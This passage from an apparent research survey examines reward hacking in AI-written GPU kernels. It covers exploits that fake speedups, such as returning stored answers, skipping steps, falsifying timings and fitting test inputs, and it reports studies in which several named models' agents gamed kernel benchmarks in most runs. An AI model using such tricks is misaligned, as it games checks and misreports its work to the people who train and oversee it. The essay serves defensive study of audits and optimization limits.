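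An audit would flag this program if it based the minimum runtime on the reference's operations. On the GPU from the earlier example, the full matrix product needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, which take at least 0.14 ms. The new program needs only 17 million multiplications. With 32-bit numbers, it reads and writes 134 MB, which takes 0.07 ms, half the supposed minimum. The program is correct for every A and B and really is faster, so the audit should accept the speedup and correct the minimum. The speedup reflects a wasteful reference more than skill in writing kernels, since the new program is a single line of ordinary PyTorch.

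Smaller savings are possible even when the reference is sensible. Strassen's algorithm multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, but it needs more additions. It also works on large matrices cut into blocks. *FalconGEMM* (2026) automates the use of such algorithms and reports speeds above the hardware's nominal peak and 7.59% to 17.85% faster than standard libraries. One round of Strassen's algorithm removes an eighth of the multiplications. If multiplication accounts for nearly all of the time, an honest kernel could finish in 12.5% less time than a limit based on the usual count, which is just enough to trigger an audit under the 10% margin that Hari and colleagues use.

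Some cases are harder to judge. One KernelBench task computes a 3D convolution, normalizes the result, replaces every positive number with zero, and then replaces every negative number with zero, so the output is always zero. CUDA-L1 wrote a program that recognizes this setting, skips the computation and returns zeros. This made it 29× faster. Preparing the array of zeros in advance, along with a few smaller changes, raised the speedup to 120×, the highest in Li and colleagues' main results, which were measured on NVIDIA's A100 GPU.

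They present it as a discovery that a human programmer might have missed. Hari and colleagues take a different view of a similar task, in which the program subtracts a number from itself, so the result is always zero. They accept that skipping the work is arguably valid, but they removed the task from their experiments because it doesn't test the optimization it was meant to test. Removal seems right for a speed reward. The program's output is correct, but a large reward for it teaches the model to look for badly designed tasks, which is a useless skill once someone fixes them.

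### Setting limits for Huawei's chips

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark with 53 operations and 1,060 test cases, applies the same idea to Huawei's Ascend 910B2, a processor built for neural networks. Gao and colleagues divide the chip into six units that work at the same time. One multiplies matrices, another handles simpler arithmetic, and the other four move data. For a given way of writing the kernel, the busiest unit sets the shortest possible time. They search over choices such as block size and the number of active cores, and use the lowest such time they find as the limit.

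This calculation is more detailed than the simple formula because it includes separate data paths and the sizes of the chip's internal memories. Data movement sets the limit in 63% of the cases. The calculation also starts from the mathematical definition of each operation instead of the reference's code, which should help with cases like the diagonal matrix if the definition describes the method that needs less arithmetic. Gao and colleagues write that no real implementation can beat their limit, but their search covers ways to arrange the work on the chip and may not include algorithms that need less arithmetic.

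CANN Bench uses the same score formula as SOL-ExecBench, but when a kernel beats the limit, it lets the score rise above 1 and flags the result for review. Gao and colleagues list three possible explanations for such a result: they derived the limit too loosely, the kernel exploits the measurement, or their model of the chip has a real gap.

The uncapped formula would be dangerous as a training reward. With a limit of 2 ms and a baseline of 6 ms, a kernel measured at 0.56 ms would score 1.56, which is high but manageable. With the same limit and a 3 ms baseline, a kernel measured at 1.1 ms would score 10. At exactly 1 ms, the formula divides by zero, and below 1 ms the score is negative. Both failures are possible whenever the baseline takes less than twice as long as the limit, so a trainer should withhold the reward until the review is complete.

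Audits will sometimes show that a limit was wrong, and old scores then need recalculating. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives each problem's limit a version number, so readers can see which limit a score refers to.

### Exploits that stay within the limit

The more serious weakness is that an exploit can stay under the limit. Suppose the best honest kernel for the 10 ms task takes 4 ms, a speedup of 2.5×. A program that computes half of the output and fills the rest with zeros might take 2.2 ms, a speedup of 4.5×. If the correctness test is loose enough to pass this program, the 5× limit won't catch it.

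To test how often this happens, Hari and colleagues gave agents based on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 up to 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench tasks. They then compared the measured times with the hardware limit, used a language model to review the code for shortcuts, and looked for programs that only called PyTorch's existing functions. The time comparison seldom flagged anything, because most of the shortcuts were not fast enough to beat the limit.

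The shortcuts nevertheless had a large effect on the results. For one GPT-5.2 agent, the checks excluded 306 attempts. Its average speedup was 2.85× with the exclusions and would have been 5.34× without them. Most of the difference came from shortcuts that the reviewing model caught. These included programs that returned a fixed answer, left out a step such as adding a constant, or replaced a complicated function with a straight line that happened to fit the test inputs. The numbers depend on the reviewing model's judgment, but a designer who relied on the time check alone would have accepted nearly all of these programs.

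The best honest kernels that Hari and colleagues found across all their agents had an average speedup of 3.91×, while the hardware limit allowed an average of 7.46×. On a typical task, an exploit could therefore show nearly twice the best honest speedup without looking physically impossible. This gap shrinks as honest kernels improve, so comparing results with the limit is a better way to detect exploits late in a task's optimization than at the start.

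The calculation behind the limit also helps a reviewer. Hari and colleagues gave their reviewing model a description of the work the limit assumes, including the main operations and the amounts of arithmetic and data. The model could then judge whether the code did that work, even if the code used a shortcut no one had seen before.

### Audits triggered by sudden gains

A trainer can also audit any suspiciously large improvement, whether or not it exceeds the limit. CUDA-L1, for example, times a program again on a second GPU if its speedup is above 3× or more than twice the previous best. A program that exploits the timer usually passes this second timing too, so Li and colleagues added a check of the code itself.

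When the reward rises sharply, a second model checks whether the program is an exploit. Li and colleagues keep a database of the exploits they have found, and the system gives the second model the three cases most similar to the new program. The database makes known tricks and their variations easier to recognize. It helps less with new kinds of exploits. The description of the required work that Hari and colleagues use is better suited to those.

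The table shows how the two triggers would treat four programs for the 10 ms task. The hardware limit is again 2 ms, and the best speedup so far is 1.5×.

| Program | Measured time | Speedup | Below the limit? | Above 3× or twice the best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fused kernel | 2.5 ms | 4× | no | yes |
| Honest method that needs far less work | 1 ms | 10× | yes | yes |
| Stored answer | 0.11 ms | 91× | yes | yes |
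| Kernel that skips a step | 4 ms | 2.5× | no | no |

Both triggers flag the stored answer, but they also flag an honest program and miss the kernel that skips a step. Lowering the threshold for sudden gains would catch more small exploits but require more reviews. In CUDA-L1's final results, three quarters of the tasks had speedups of 2.25× or less, so a threshold of 3× would have sent fewer than a quarter of the final kernels for review. A trainer can also check ordinary results at random to find exploits that produce no sudden gain.

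The audit has to happen before the reward reaches the model. Hari and colleagues reviewed their agents' programs only after the experiments, and found that once an agent had used a shortcut, its later attempts tended to keep it. These later attempts improve little on the previous best, so an audit triggered by sudden gains may flag only the first use of the shortcut. The problem would be worse in reinforcement learning, because each reward for the exploit also changes the model's weights and makes the exploit more common on other tasks.

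Telling the agent not to cheat is no substitute for auditing its results. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that returned stored outputs and achieved implausibly large speedups, and it added rules against this to every agent's instructions. Hari and colleagues tested such instructions on GPT-5-mini in four setups. The number of shortcuts fell in two of them, from 9 to 1 and from 35 to 19, but rose in the other two, from 3 to 11 and from 50 to 95.

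A good audit changes the conditions that an exploit might depend on. Lin and colleagues' checks rejected 14.5% of their agents' submissions as exploits. For each timed run, they give the program fresh copies of its inputs at new memory addresses, so it can't identify an input by its address. They also clear the GPU's cache, because data left there from the previous run can make even an honest kernel look faster than the memory traffic allows. CANN Bench keeps 80 hidden cases for each operation and can optionally rerun the program with different input values.

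If the speedup survives these changes, someone still has to work out how the kernel saved the time. A profiler, a tool that records what the GPU did during a run, can show how much data the kernel moved and how much arithmetic it performed. If a kernel for the 10 ms task moved only 1 GB, it either uses a method that needs less data movement or skips part of the task, and reading the code should show which. Lin and colleagues have a human review every program before it can become a new baseline, because all later kernels on that problem will be scored against it.

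## How much optimization it takes before the top scores are exploits

The hardware limits how fast an honest kernel can run, but not how fast an exploit can appear to run. If the limit for a task is correctly estimated as a 5× speedup and some program can fake 18×, every score above 5× comes from an exploit. A method that keeps raising the score will therefore eventually reach exploits. How long that takes depends on how common the exploit is at the start, how far it outscores honest kernels, and how the method uses the scores.

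### One exploit in a thousand

Suppose every program a model writes for a task passes the tests. Out of 1,000 programs, 999 are honest kernels that score 1.5×, and one is an exploit that scores 18×. The simplest way to optimize for speed is best-of-n, which draws n programs and keeps the one with the highest score. It returns the exploit whenever the draw includes it, which happens with probability

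1 − 0.999^n.

If the designer picks the top-scoring program, the chance that it is an exploit is 1% when the model writes 10 programs, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000, and it exceeds 50% at 693. If the designer instead picks at random among the programs that pass, the chance stays at 0.1% however many the model writes.

All the honest kernels score the same in this example, so selecting among them gains nothing. Now suppose that 899 of the 1,000 programs run at 1×, 90 at 1.5× and 10 at 2.5×, and that the remaining program, the exploit, has a real speedup of 1×. The table shows what best-of-n returns on average.

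| Programs drawn | Chance of the exploit | Average measured speedup | Average real speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.08× | 1.06× |
| 10 | 1% | 1.59× | 1.42× |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.64× | 2.03× |
| 200 | 18% | 5.20× | 2.12× |
| 1,000 | 63% | 12.3× | 1.55× |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 18.0× | 1.00× |

The measured speedup rises with each increase in the number of draws in the table. The real speedup doubles by about 200 draws and then falls below its starting value, because further draws make the exploit more likely to appear but don't produce a faster legitimate kernel.

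*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the true reward from best-of-n has at most one peak as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the true reward rising and then falling on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, when learned models score the answers.

### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With the optional KL penalty, training maximizes

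average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies each program's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the same formula as a simple model of flexible training.

In the first example, the exploit scores 16.5 more than an honest kernel, so training multiplies its odds by exp(16.5/β). The odds start at 1 to 999 and become even when exp(16.5/β) = 999, or β ≈ 2.39. The table also shows how much training would favor an honest 2× kernel over a 1.5× one under the same penalty.

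| Penalty strength β | Share of exploits | Increase in the odds of 2× over 1.5× |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.05 times |
| 5 | 2.6% | 1.11 times |
| 3 | 20% | 1.18 times |
| 2.39 | 50% | 1.23 times |
| 2 | 79% | 1.28 times |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 1.65 times |

In the table, every penalty strong enough to keep exploits rare also stops nearly all learning about honest speed, because the exploit's lead is 33 times the honest kernel's lead of 0.5. Under a pass/fail reward, exploits and honest kernels that pass both earn 1, so their relative odds don't change at any β.

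The formula gives the policy that training would reach if it fully optimized the objective, so a short run may stop well before that point. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the effective scale of β, so the figure of 2.39 applies only to the undivided speedup. Without the penalty, as in the training run by Baronio and colleagues, the optimal policy produces only the exploit.

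### How overoptimization looks with learned reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from learned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how true quality changes as a model optimizes an imperfect score. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of one large reward model as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. Then they optimized language models against each proxy, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked the large model's score.

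The true score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score is roughly

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their scores held up longer.

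At a given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

They also work out what pure noise would do. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a one-point rise in the proxy brings an expected rise in the true score of

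variance of the true score ÷ (variance of the true score + variance of the noise).

This fraction is never negative, so noise of this kind wastes effort but can't make further optimization lower the true score. The fall in the true score must have another cause, and they mainly attribute it to extremal Goodhart, since the optimized answers no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on. For kernels, this means that ordinary timing jitter would not produce the decline in the best-of-n table, which requires a program whose score is badly wrong.

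The details of these curves may not apply to kernels. A learned reward model makes errors of many sizes on many answers, which produces a smooth curve. A clock is accurate for most programs but badly wrong for a few, so the results may look fine until the optimizer finds one of those programs.

### Extreme errors and the limits of a KL penalty

In the one-in-1,000 example, a strong enough penalty keeps the exploit rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that for some kinds of error no penalty is strong enough. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error and consider how quickly large errors become rare. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence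 from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof moves a small amount of probability onto extreme scores. Suppose the chance that a program's measured speedup exceeds t is 1/t², and raise that chance to 10/t:

- With t = 1,000, the programs above t go from one in a million to one in a hundred. This adds at least 10 to the average measured speedup, and the KL divergence is about 0.08.
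- With t = 1,000,000, they go from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The average still rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015.

Nearly all the programs are the same as before, so the real average speed hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also expect that under a fixed cap on the KL divergence, true quality would probably end up near its starting level. In their toy model, once the average reward is large, a policy gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

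A timer's errors are bounded, so strictly speaking they can't be heavy-tailed. If the reference takes 10 ms and the clock's smallest step is 1 microsecond, the largest finite speedup it can measure is 10,000×. Kwa and colleagues point out that the same is true of any finite set of outputs, and they count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it behaves that way over a wide enough range. Speedup ratios can span such a range. At β = 10, which kept the 18× exploit at 0.5%, the formula would multiply the odds of a second exploit that scores 1,000× by about 10^43. Even if that exploit started out in only one in a trillion programs, the best policy would write almost nothing else.

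They prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If such an error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without bound. Kernels break two of these conditions. Honest speed has a limit, but this matters less, because with independent errors a weaker penalty would still push honest speed toward that limit. The lack of independence matters more, because a program that returns a stored answer gets its huge score by doing no work, so it has a large error and little real speed at the same time.

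Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Gao and colleagues had found overoptimization even with models of this kind, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models were not independent of quality. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can distort the goal if the designer cares about extreme values.

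El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether further optimization is useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form). A kernel exploit fits the weak form if it runs as fast as the average honest program, and the strong form if it is slower or gives wrong answers on inputs the tests don't cover.

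### Why a proxy first helps and then harms

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It treats a policy as a point in space whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The proxy reward and the true reward are each a direction in this space, and the average of each reward rises steadily as the policy moves in that reward's direction.

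Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face and has to slide along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction may lower the true reward. With each further turn, the proxy rises less per unit of distance, and the true reward may start to fall if it hasn't already.

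Under a speed reward, the model first raises both measured and real speed by writing its slow kernels less often. Once it has settled on its fastest legitimate kernel, it can raise the score only by discovering a faster one or by using an exploit.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the decline is in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They varied the world, the reward and the gap between the proxy and true rewards, and collected 30,400 results. The true reward rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of them.

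The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer sets θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times the proxy's steepest possible slope. With θ = 30°, the threshold is half the steepest slope. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, this rule prevented every decline in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Because the rule is designed to be safe for every true reward within the angle θ, it often stops training while the actual one is still rising.

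The guarantee fails if θ is too small, and a large exploit makes θ hard to guess. Suppose four programs have real speedups of 1×, 2×, 4× and 1×, but the timer wrongly measures the last one at 90×. That error increases the angle between measured and real speed from 0° to about 116°, so if the policy starts by choosing all four equally often, even the first step toward the proxy lowers real speed. A designer would fix the timer if they knew about the exploit, and would otherwise choose a θ that is much too small.

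Checking real speed directly is a more practical way to decide when to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a method for finding the best n for best-of-n, but it needs samples of the true reward. For kernels, these would come from audits, and the choice of programs to audit matters a great deal. In the example, 20 programs picked at random have a 2% chance of including the exploit. If the designer instead audits the winners of 20 separate draws of 200 programs each, the chance is 98%. The model has to write 4,000 programs, but the designer still audits only 20.

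### Choosing from the top fraction instead of the maximum

Another way to limit optimization is to stop always choosing the highest-scoring program. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the options from a trusted distribution by score and picks one at random from a chosen top fraction. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the main guarantee. Choosing from the top 10% makes any option at most 10 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 10 times as large. For the top 1%, the factor is 100.

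The table applies this to the second example, in which honest kernels run at 1×, 1.5× and 2.5×.

| Method | Chance of the exploit | Average real speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.1% | 1.06× |
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.60× |
| Top 1% | 10% | 2.35× |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 1.00× |
| Best of 200 | 18% | 2.12× |

Sampling from the top 1% gives a higher real speed than best-of-n at its peak, with fewer exploits. It works well here because good legitimate kernels are ten times as common as the exploit. The designer would have to know this ratio in advance to choose 1%, since sampling from the top 0.1% returns the exploit every time.

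Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of the score. Suppose the proxy never underestimates an option, and overestimates by k on average over the trusted distribution. The real average is then at least

measured average − k/q.

In the example, the exploit's score is 17 too high and it appears once in 1,000 programs, so k = 0.017. The top 1% has a measured average of 4.05×, and subtracting k/0.01 = 1.7 gives 2.35×, exactly the real average in the table. *Another view of quantilizers* explains why a quantilizer is the right choice for a cautious designer. If the proxy is accurate only on average over the trusted distribution, a rare option could have an enormous error without changing that average much. The quantilizer gives the best guaranteed result against the worst such errors.

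The same limit applies to rare good options. Suppose the model writes an honest 4.5× kernel once in 100,000 attempts. The top-1% method returns it at most once in 1,000 tries, even if no exploit exists. This is a serious drawback because speed rewards are often used to get exceptional kernels.

Quantilizers also depend on a fixed trusted distribution, whereas reinforcement learning changes the distribution at every step. Suppose a trainer keeps the top 10% of programs, trains the model to write only programs like those, and repeats the process with the new model. The exploit's share would rise from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 100%, so three rounds of mild selection would have the same effect as choosing from the top 0.1% once.

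Carey tested the idea on three simple video games and control tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and reinforcement learning taught it to fall over. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations and beat full optimization on all three tasks. One quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations on the robot task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two.

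A related method, soft best-of-n, also draws n options but picks one at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot actions with 75 candidates per choice. The improvement was modest, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

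### When the exploit is too rare or scores too low

The argument that optimization eventually makes the top scores exploits holds only if an exploit exists, the policy can find it, and it outscores honest work. If the test machine blocks every way to falsify the timing or skip the work, no amount of optimization will produce an exploit.

Training can also reinforce an exploit only if the policy samples it. The formula for the KL penalty doesn't account for this. It gives nearly all the probability to the 1,000× exploit that appears once in a trillion programs, but a run of 800,000 programs will almost certainly never sample it.

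In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how well this kind of exposure predicts what a policy will exploit. They used GRPO to train a small model on math problems, with another language model judging the answers. Some judges accept meaningless answers, such as a single opening brace. For each such answer, the researchers multiplied how often the policy wrote it at the start of training by how often the judge accepted it. The answer with the highest product was the first to take over in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred. The answer the judge accepted most often was first in only 6 of those runs.

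Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses fit any of the 14 patterns, too few to study, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to produce such responses more often. In the main runs, no pattern took over if the policy was expected to earn fewer than about two rewards per step from it at the start. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes two settings in which the judge favored a habit the model rarely showed, such as ending politely, and the model did not learn to exploit it within the usual training time.

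An exploit that appears once in 1,000 programs is common enough that it could take hold during a training run. In the run by Li, Liu and colleagues that sampled 1,024 programs per step, it would appear about once a step. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, each winning pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it took hold. At one reward per step, that would take between 234 and 804 steps, and the run by Li, Liu and colleagues lasted 768. The exploit would probably take hold sooner, because each reward makes it more common.

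Exploitation in their main runs occurred only on hard problems, but a speed reward could cause it on easy ones too. Their judge gave every accepted answer the same reward, so on an easy problem a fake answer scored no better than the many correct ones. Under an open-ended speed reward, an 18× exploit earns far more than the other programs in its group, even when they are all correct.

How often a policy exploits loopholes at the start of training doesn't determine when an exploit takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of the samples exploited them. Some policies that started with more exploits took longer to reach that point. Sampling more programs per problem and moving from easy problems to hard ones each made policies reach it sooner. These findings are compatible with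 Lyu and colleagues' result, because Lyu and colleagues compared exploits competing within the same run, while Deng and colleagues compared runs with different settings.

Finally, the exploit has to outscore honest work. Suppose the exploit in the second example scored 2× instead of 18×. Best-of-n would return it 3.5% of the time with 100 draws but only about 0.003% with 1,000, because 1,000 draws nearly always include an honest 2.5× kernel. Stronger selection thus removes small exploits of this kind, but not tricks that a program can add to honest work. If a coding habit makes any kernel look 20% faster, the best honest kernel will always score higher with the habit than without it.

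### Distance from the start is a poor warning sign

Designers can't rely only on how far a policy has moved to catch exploits. Wahi shows with a small counterexample that this distance alone doesn't determine how exposed a policy is to a faulty score. Three outputs are equally likely at the start. All are worthless, but the scorer wrongly gives the second one a 1. One new policy moves most of its probability to the first output. Its KL divergence from the start is 0.280, and its average score falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another raises the second output's probability to 0.4. Its KL divergence is only 0.013, but its average score rises to 0.40.

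With kernels too, raising the exploit from one in 1,000 programs to 5% gives a KL divergence of about 0.15 and adds 0.8 to the average measured speedup. If the model instead learns to write only one honest style of kernel that it used 1% of the time at the start, the KL divergence is 4.6, so a monitor that measures only KL divergence would flag the honest change and miss the exploit.

Whether optimization helps at first also depends on which outputs the scorer overrates. Wahi calculates this for five possible outputs and two scorers. The first scorer overrates two outputs that are rare at the start. As best-of-n draws more samples, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10. The second scorer overrates the most common output, and true quality falls from the start. In kernel training, true quality could likewise fall from the start if the timer rewards caching and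 the model already caches its results habitually.

### Extremal Goodhart or a faulty clock

The program that returns a stored answer can exploit the timer from the first step of training. This may not count as extremal Goodhart, in which a good measure fails only at extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that works at ordinary wind speeds but reads too low once the wind exceeds its limit.

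Some timing errors benefit only very fast kernels. A clock that counts in steps of 10 microseconds can time a 5 ms kernel accurately, but it may report 0 for one that takes 3 microseconds.

Storing the answer is different, because it works at any speed. A kernel that actually runs at 0.5× could use the trick on a few of its timed calls and score an ordinary 1.2×. This fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart in which someone changes the measurement without affecting the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. When an agent manipulates the metric because of an incentive that someone else set, they classify it as a cobra effect, a form of adversarial Goodhart. A policy that learns to falsify its timings for reward fits that description fairly well, whether or not it has anything like an intention.

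The extremal label still describes how selection finds the exploit. Best-of-n only picks the highest score and doesn't manipulate anything. In the one-in-1,000 example, a typical program's score is genuine, but the highest score is false. This matches Demski and Garrabrant's description of extremal Goodhart, in which optimizing too hard leads away from typical outputs. So the program's method is causal, but a search can arrive at it in an extremal way. The extremal description no longer fits if the exploit is already common at the start, as with Wahi's second scorer.

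If the measure fails only at extreme scores, limiting optimization can keep the policy in the range where the measure works. If the trick also works at ordinary scores, a limit only slows its spread, and the designer needs to fix the timer or the tests. Many kernel exploits are probably of the second kind, since most of the shortcuts that Hari and colleagues found stayed within the hardware limit. A designer can check a particular trick by adding it to a deliberately slow kernel. If the measured speed rises and the real speed does not, the measurement also fails at ordinary speeds.

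## What happened when speed was optimized for longer

Optimizing longer for speed made false speedups more common in some experiments and less common in others. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reported the clearest increase in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which they later reprinted as an appendix to *SpecBench*. They gave AI agents 100 steps to improve a program, then compared the score the agents could see with a hidden score.

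The study involved no training. Each agent is a fixed language model inside a search program. At every step the model proposes edits, the search program measures the result, and a tree search chooses which version to edit next. Zhao and colleagues used three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) on two kinds of task:

- The 43 kernel tasks came from KernelBench and included activation functions, normalization layers and attention. The visible score was the kernel's speedup when timed on its own. For the hidden score, the researchers put the kernel into a complete model and measured how fast the model trained.
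- The ten contest problems came from ALE-Bench, a set of scheduling, packing and graph problems where programs compete on the quality of their solutions. The visible score used a few test cases and the hidden score used the full set.

Each model tried every task three times in each of five configurations, one plain and four with a self-critique step, for a total of 1,935 kernel runs and 450 contest runs. A run counted as reward hacking if its visible score improved but its hidden score did not. For kernels, this meant a visible speedup above 1× with a hidden speedup of 1× or less, or a kernel that failed in the hidden test.

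By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the contest runs counted as reward hacking. In the plain configuration, the rate on kernels ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The definition also counts some legitimate kernels as reward hacking. Suppose a kernel makes one operation 1.5× faster, but the operation takes up only 1% of each training step, so the step gets 0.33% shorter. If the timer's errors have a standard deviation of 1%, the hidden test will show no speedup about 37% of the time, and the kernel will be misclassified.

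Many of the false speedups probably have a worse cause. Zhao and colleagues mention kernels that turn off gradients needed for training, work only for a narrow set of array shapes, or lower the precision of the whole program. The 73.8% is the share of runs whose visible speedup was no use in training. The share that involved deliberate tricks is unknown, because they don't say how many runs fall into each group.

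### Longer runs or more chances

On the kernel tasks, the gap between visible and real success grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. These figures are described as the percentage of reward hacking in the abstract, and as the difference between the success rates on the visible and hidden scores in the results section.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the honest gains come in the early steps and that later search increasingly favors exploits. The agent builds on versions that score well, so once it has found an exploit, later versions tend to inherit it.

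More steps also give an agent more chances to find an exploit, even if it never becomes more inclined to use one. If every step on every task had the same chance of producing a false speedup, a rate of 26.4% after 10 steps would imply about 3% per step and about 95% after 100 steps, but the actual figure was 57.8%. This calculation is rough because the published figure is a difference between two rates, but it suggests that new false speedups became rarer per step as the search went on. Perhaps some tasks have an easy exploit that agents find early, and others have none that agents can find.

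An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing a single 100-step run with ten independent 10-step runs, keeping the program with the best visible score in each case. Both methods try 100 programs, so if the long run still produced more false speedups, building on earlier exploits would be part of the cause.

Most of the false speedups in this study were probably modest. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between visible and real improvement as a share of the starting performance. A kernel with a visible speedup of 1.8× and no real gain would have a gap of 0.8. In the plain configuration, the average gap on kernels was 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.77 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.96 for GPT-5.1-Codex. If one run in ten had shown a false speedup of 18×, those runs alone would have contributed 1.7 to the average. Most of the false speedups were therefore at scores that a legitimate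 kernel could also reach, as were most of the shortcuts that Hari and colleagues found.

### Asking agents to look for their own exploits

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an agent can detect its own exploits. In the self-critique step, the model receives its search history, including the code changes and scores, and assesses whether it is exploiting the benchmark. If it flags an exploit, the warning goes into its later prompts. The scoring doesn't change, so an exploit is still the easiest way to raise the score.

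The researchers triggered the step either at random, after a fixed share of the steps, or whenever the visible score reached a new best. The table shows the share of runs that counted as reward hacking, averaged over the three models.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernels | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
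| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On kernels, two of the settings reduced reward hacking by 17 and 19 percentage points. It is unclear why reviewing 15% of the steps would help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Each kernel figure is based on 387 runs, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation, but someone should repeat the result before a designer adopts the 15% setting.

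Reviewing each new best score makes more sense as a rule, since that is when a new exploit would first raise the score. It gave the lowest exploit rate on kernels but the highest on contest problems, possibly because a kernel exploit often shows in the code, while a contest program that only fits the visible test cases may look normal. That could explain why self-critique didn't help on contest problems, but not why the exploit rate rose. With only ten problems, part of the increase may be chance.

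### A lineage of agents selected on hidden scores

A few months later, mostly the same team found the opposite trend in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They started with a simple agent made of search rules, prompts and memory around a fixed language model. A second agent repeatedly rewrote the first agent's code, tested each rewrite on a set of tasks, and kept it if it scored higher than the best version so far. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven.

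The researchers then gave three agents from this lineage a separate test on kernels, with 20 steps per run. They placed each finished kernel in a training run for a small language model or one of two image models, giving 38 kernel-model pairs. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel's speedup on its own was above 1.02× but the kernel lost more than half of that speedup in the training run or crashed there. The reward hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the final version, from step 85. An agent that human engineers had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%.

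These results don't contradict the earlier study, because the loop spent the long optimization on the agent's code, while every agent had the same 20 steps to work on a kernel. Selection also worked differently. An agent saw only the visible score while it worked on a task, but the loop chose between agents by their scores on hidden data, so versions that merely inflated their visible scores had no advantage.

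About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had a higher visible score than the current best agent but a lower hidden score. A loop that relied on visible scores would have selected them over that agent.

The kernel test had only 38 pairs, and the percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of them. The nine-pair decline from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the final agent beat the human-built one by only three pairs, which could easily be chance. The selection tasks included no kernels, so if the decline is real, the agents carried over something they had gained on other kinds of work.

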